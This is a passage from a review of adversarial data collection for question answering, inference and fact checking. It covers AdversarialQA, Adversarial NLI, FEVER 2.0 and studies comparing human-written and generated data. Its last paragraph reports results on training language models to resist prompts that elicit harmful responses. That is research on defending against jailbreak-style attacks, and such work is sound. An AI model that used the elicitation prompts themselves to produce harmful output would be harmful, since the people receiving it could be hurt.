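In the live test, each crowd worker tried to fool one of the four models, chosen at random, without knowing which. Workers earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for each valid question the model got wrong. An expert checked those questions. Training on the generated data halved the rate at which workers fooled the model. Adding another 1.5 million questions barely changed the model's scores on AdversarialQA but made it easier to fool.

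The generated questions also raised scores on nine of twelve other question-answering datasets, by up to 8.8 points. Bartolo and colleagues describe the declines on the other three as insignificant, but F1 on one of them, TriviaQA, fell from 70.8% to 65.5% with the extra 1.5 million questions.

This method still depends on people, because the generator was trained on human-written adversarial questions. A model trained only on generated questions also scored 8.3 points lower on the hardest set than one trained on the human-written data.

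### Suggesting questions to annotators

Generated data can only be as varied as the generator's output, so *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021) used the generator to assist human writers. A worker highlights an answer in the passage, and the generator suggests a question that the worker can accept, edit or reject. In some versions, it also suggests the answer. The researchers collected 2,000 questions in each of 20 settings, had three other workers check each question, and trained a model on each set.

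The table compares four settings. In the last two, the assistant had been trained on AdversarialQA and also suggested answers. "Other datasets" is the average F1 score on question-answering datasets from other sources.

| Setting | Median seconds per question | Valid and fooled the model (%) | F1 on questions written to defeat BERT (%) | F1 on other datasets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model to beat, no assistant | 57.2 | 0.63 | 28.3 | 52.0 |
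| Model to beat, no assistant | 61.5 | 1.86 | 34.2 | 58.8 |
| Assistant offers its most probable questions | 38.5 | 5.63 | 40.3 | 55.9 |
| Assistant offers questions the model answers badly | 44.2 | 9.46 | 36.2 | 55.2 |

With the last kind of assistant, workers wrote 28% faster than without one and fooled the model five times as often. The time needed for each valid question that fooled the model fell from 81 minutes to 11.

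However, the questions that fooled the model most often were not the best training data. The assistant's most probable questions fooled the model less often, but training on them gave better results on the questions written to fool BERT. On the other datasets, adversarial questions written without an assistant gave the best results, ahead of all 15 settings that combined an assistant with a model to fool. The assistant made collection much more efficient, but its suggestions may have narrowed the range of questions people wrote.

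### Three rounds of human writing

In *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019), people wrote all the examples, and the model they tried to fool improved between rounds. Each writer received a short text and a label (entailment, neutral or contradiction) and tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but misled the model. After each attempt, the writer saw the model's probabilities and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people checked each sentence that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers then added the new examples to the training data for the next model.

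| Round | Model to beat | Training examples collected | Fooled the model and passed the check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 16,946 | 18.3 |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | 45,460 | 8.1 |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models, trained on more data | 100,459 | 8.6 |

The third round also used news, fiction and other new sources. On Wikipedia texts alone, its rate was 6.9%.

Nie and colleagues tested the new data by replacing part of an ordinary training set with the same number of adversarial examples. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 45.1% to 72.6% on round 1 and from about 27% to 42% on round 3. Guessing gives 33% on both. Its accuracy on ordinary inference data hardly changed.

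The gains on the later rounds are hard to interpret. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on round 2 and 44.4% on round 3. A version given only the written sentence, without the text it was about, scored 46.3% and 42.8%. Much of the improvement could come from clues in the writers' wording. But a model trained only on this data reached about 86% on MNLI, an ordinary inference dataset, so the data also taught some real inference.

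Part of the test set came from writers whose work never appeared in the training data, so it tests whether a model learned individual writers' habits. Before RoBERTa trained on any adversarial examples, it scored 31.4% on these writers' sentences and 31.1% on the whole test set. After training on all three rounds, it scored 49.7% on these writers' sentences and 53.7% on the whole set. The 4-point gap appeared only after training, which suggests that the model learned some of those habits, although Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible.

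Tests from outside the project gave mixed results. On the rule-generated stress tests of Naik and colleagues, adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and its accuracy on antonyms by four to five points. It made almost no difference on the tests of negation and word overlap.

Nie and colleagues also found that verified examples that had fooled the model were much more useful for training than the same number of unverified ones. This doesn't show how much of the difference came from wrong labels, because the model had already answered the unverified examples correctly. They may have been less useful because they were easier.

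Researchers have kept using the data as a test: *Lost in Inference* (2024) chose round 3 for testing large language models.

### The dispute over other data

Trying to fool a model changes what people write, so the resulting data may be less useful elsewhere. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this with a randomised experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). One group of crowd workers wrote questions to fool the model BERT, another wrote questions to fool the model ELECTRA, and a third wrote ordinary questions. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group.

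Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial tests. On AdversarialQA's hardest part, RoBERTa got 21.9% of answers exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On twelve datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of them, often by more than 10 points. On the biomedical dataset BioASQ, it got 35.1% of answers exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after training on questions that had fooled it. A frequent exception was DROP, another adversarially collected dataset.

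One possible reason is that the adversarial training data contained fewer questions about dates. In held-out sets of equal size, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so workers earned more by asking about something else.

A random selection of the adversarial group's questions, including failed attempts, generally made better training data than only the questions that fooled the model. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. Wrong labels may also partly explain the result, because other workers checked only about a fifth of the questions, and a mislabelled question is more likely to be counted as fooling the model.

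In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued that one round of collection was too few. They had three groups of workers write inference examples about ten paragraphs over 20 rounds. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool the same model throughout, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Several other workers checked the label of every example. The final test had almost 1,000 examples, which experts wrote without trying to fool a model.

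Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples from the third group reached 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial examples were more varied and contained fewer wording clues. A classifier shown only the written sentence was right on 69.7% of them, compared with 75.4% of the ordinary examples. Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues considered this worthwhile because accuracy with ordinary data had levelled off.

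This result only partly answers the objection, because the expert test used the same ten paragraphs as the training data, which had about 700 examples for each. On two inference datasets with other texts, models trained on the three kinds of data performed similarly, and none was clearly better than the starting model. Many rounds of well-checked adversarial data can cover a narrow area better than ordinary data, but the experiment gives no evidence that the benefit extends beyond that area.

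### Repairing fact checkers

CUNLP was the only team to repair its system in the FEVER 2.0 contest. According to Thorne and colleagues, the system's resilience rose by 3.69 points to 36.61%, and its FEVER score on ordinary claims rose by 1.72 points to 68.80%. The repaired system was still slightly less resilient than Papelo's unrepaired one.

The gain is weak evidence about the effect of training on adversarial claims, because the team also changed the system. The team added a neural network for finding pages when a claim needs more than one, changed how the system selects sentences, and wrote arithmetic rules for comparing dates. It based these changes on its own attacks, which were also part of the contest's test data, so the improvement on other people's attacks may have been smaller.

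AdvERSEM, the method that edits a claim's meaning graph, gives more direct evidence. Dhole and colleagues trained two language models on claims from the contest, with and without automatically edited versions. On their 200 hand-corrected test claims, adding the edited versions raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 79.3% to 86.4% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 74.9% to 77.9%. With 200 claims, the margin of error on these differences is roughly 7 to 8 points. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because the claims came from only 20 originals. The paper also reports two different scores for Llama before any training, 68.0% and 76.6%. If the second is right, training on both the original and edited claims raised Llama's accuracy by only 1.3 points.

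Adding edited claims to the training data helped GPT-4o-mini most on claims with a word such as "hardly" added to reverse the meaning. It got 14 of 20 right before training, 11 after training on ordinary claims alone, and 16 after training on both ordinary and edited claims. It also improved from 12 to 16 on claims with expressions of doubt meant to flip the label.

These gains should be treated with caution because people had often disagreed with the automatic labels for such flipped claims. The same edits produced both the training and test claims, so the model may have learned the method's labelling convention. For example, it could learn to answer REFUTES to any claim that the public doubts something, even when the evidence doesn't mention public opinion. Correcting the test claims by hand reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the test had no NOT ENOUGH INFO label.

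Performance on ordinary contest claims hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's best result was 89.7% with edited claims and 88.5% without them, a difference of about one claim. On edited claims from another dataset, AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 67.4%, but those claims were labeled automatically.

### Generated and human data since 2024

In the fairest comparison, people and a current language model would write the same number of adversarial examples, every label would be checked, and the test data would come from neither source. There seems to be no such study with 2026 models. Recent work compares ordinary human-written and generated data, or different kinds of generated data.

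Ashok and May (2024), in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, gradually replaced human training examples with ones from GPT-3.5 on eight fact-checking and question-answering datasets, including FEVER. Replacing up to 90% usually reduced accuracy only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced it much more. In a training set of 5,000 examples, including just 125 human ones was reliably better than including none. The pattern also held when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the examples.

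The value of human examples varied widely. On the inference dataset WANLI, adding 200 human examples helped as much as adding about 17,700 generated ones on average. On FEVER, the median equivalent was 237 generated examples, because accuracy had already levelled off. The generated examples contained more wording copied from the evidence, while people were more likely to rephrase it. This matters for adversarial training because paraphrase was one of the hardest attacks in the FEVER 2.0 contest.

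Generated data doesn't necessarily strengthen a model's shortcuts. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) trained one copy of Llama 2 on inference examples generated by another. They tested it on HANS, a dataset built to catch models that answer "entailment" whenever two sentences use the same words. Examples in which every word of the second sentence appeared in the first were about twice as common in the generated data as in the human data. But the shortcut was almost equally reliable in both, since 92% of such generated examples and 90% of the human ones were entailments.

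Training on the generated data did not consistently make the model worse on HANS, but human data usually helped more or did less harm. When Zhang and Pavlick selected generated examples in which the shortcut always worked, accuracy dropped towards zero on cases where the shortcut fails. The choice of generated examples can therefore matter more than the fact that a model wrote them.

The choice of training prompts also mattered in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026), which trained language models to resist harmful requests. Training on the 16 generated prompts per behaviour most likely to elicit the harmful response gave 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least likely. Training on only one of the most likely prompts per behaviour gave 46%.
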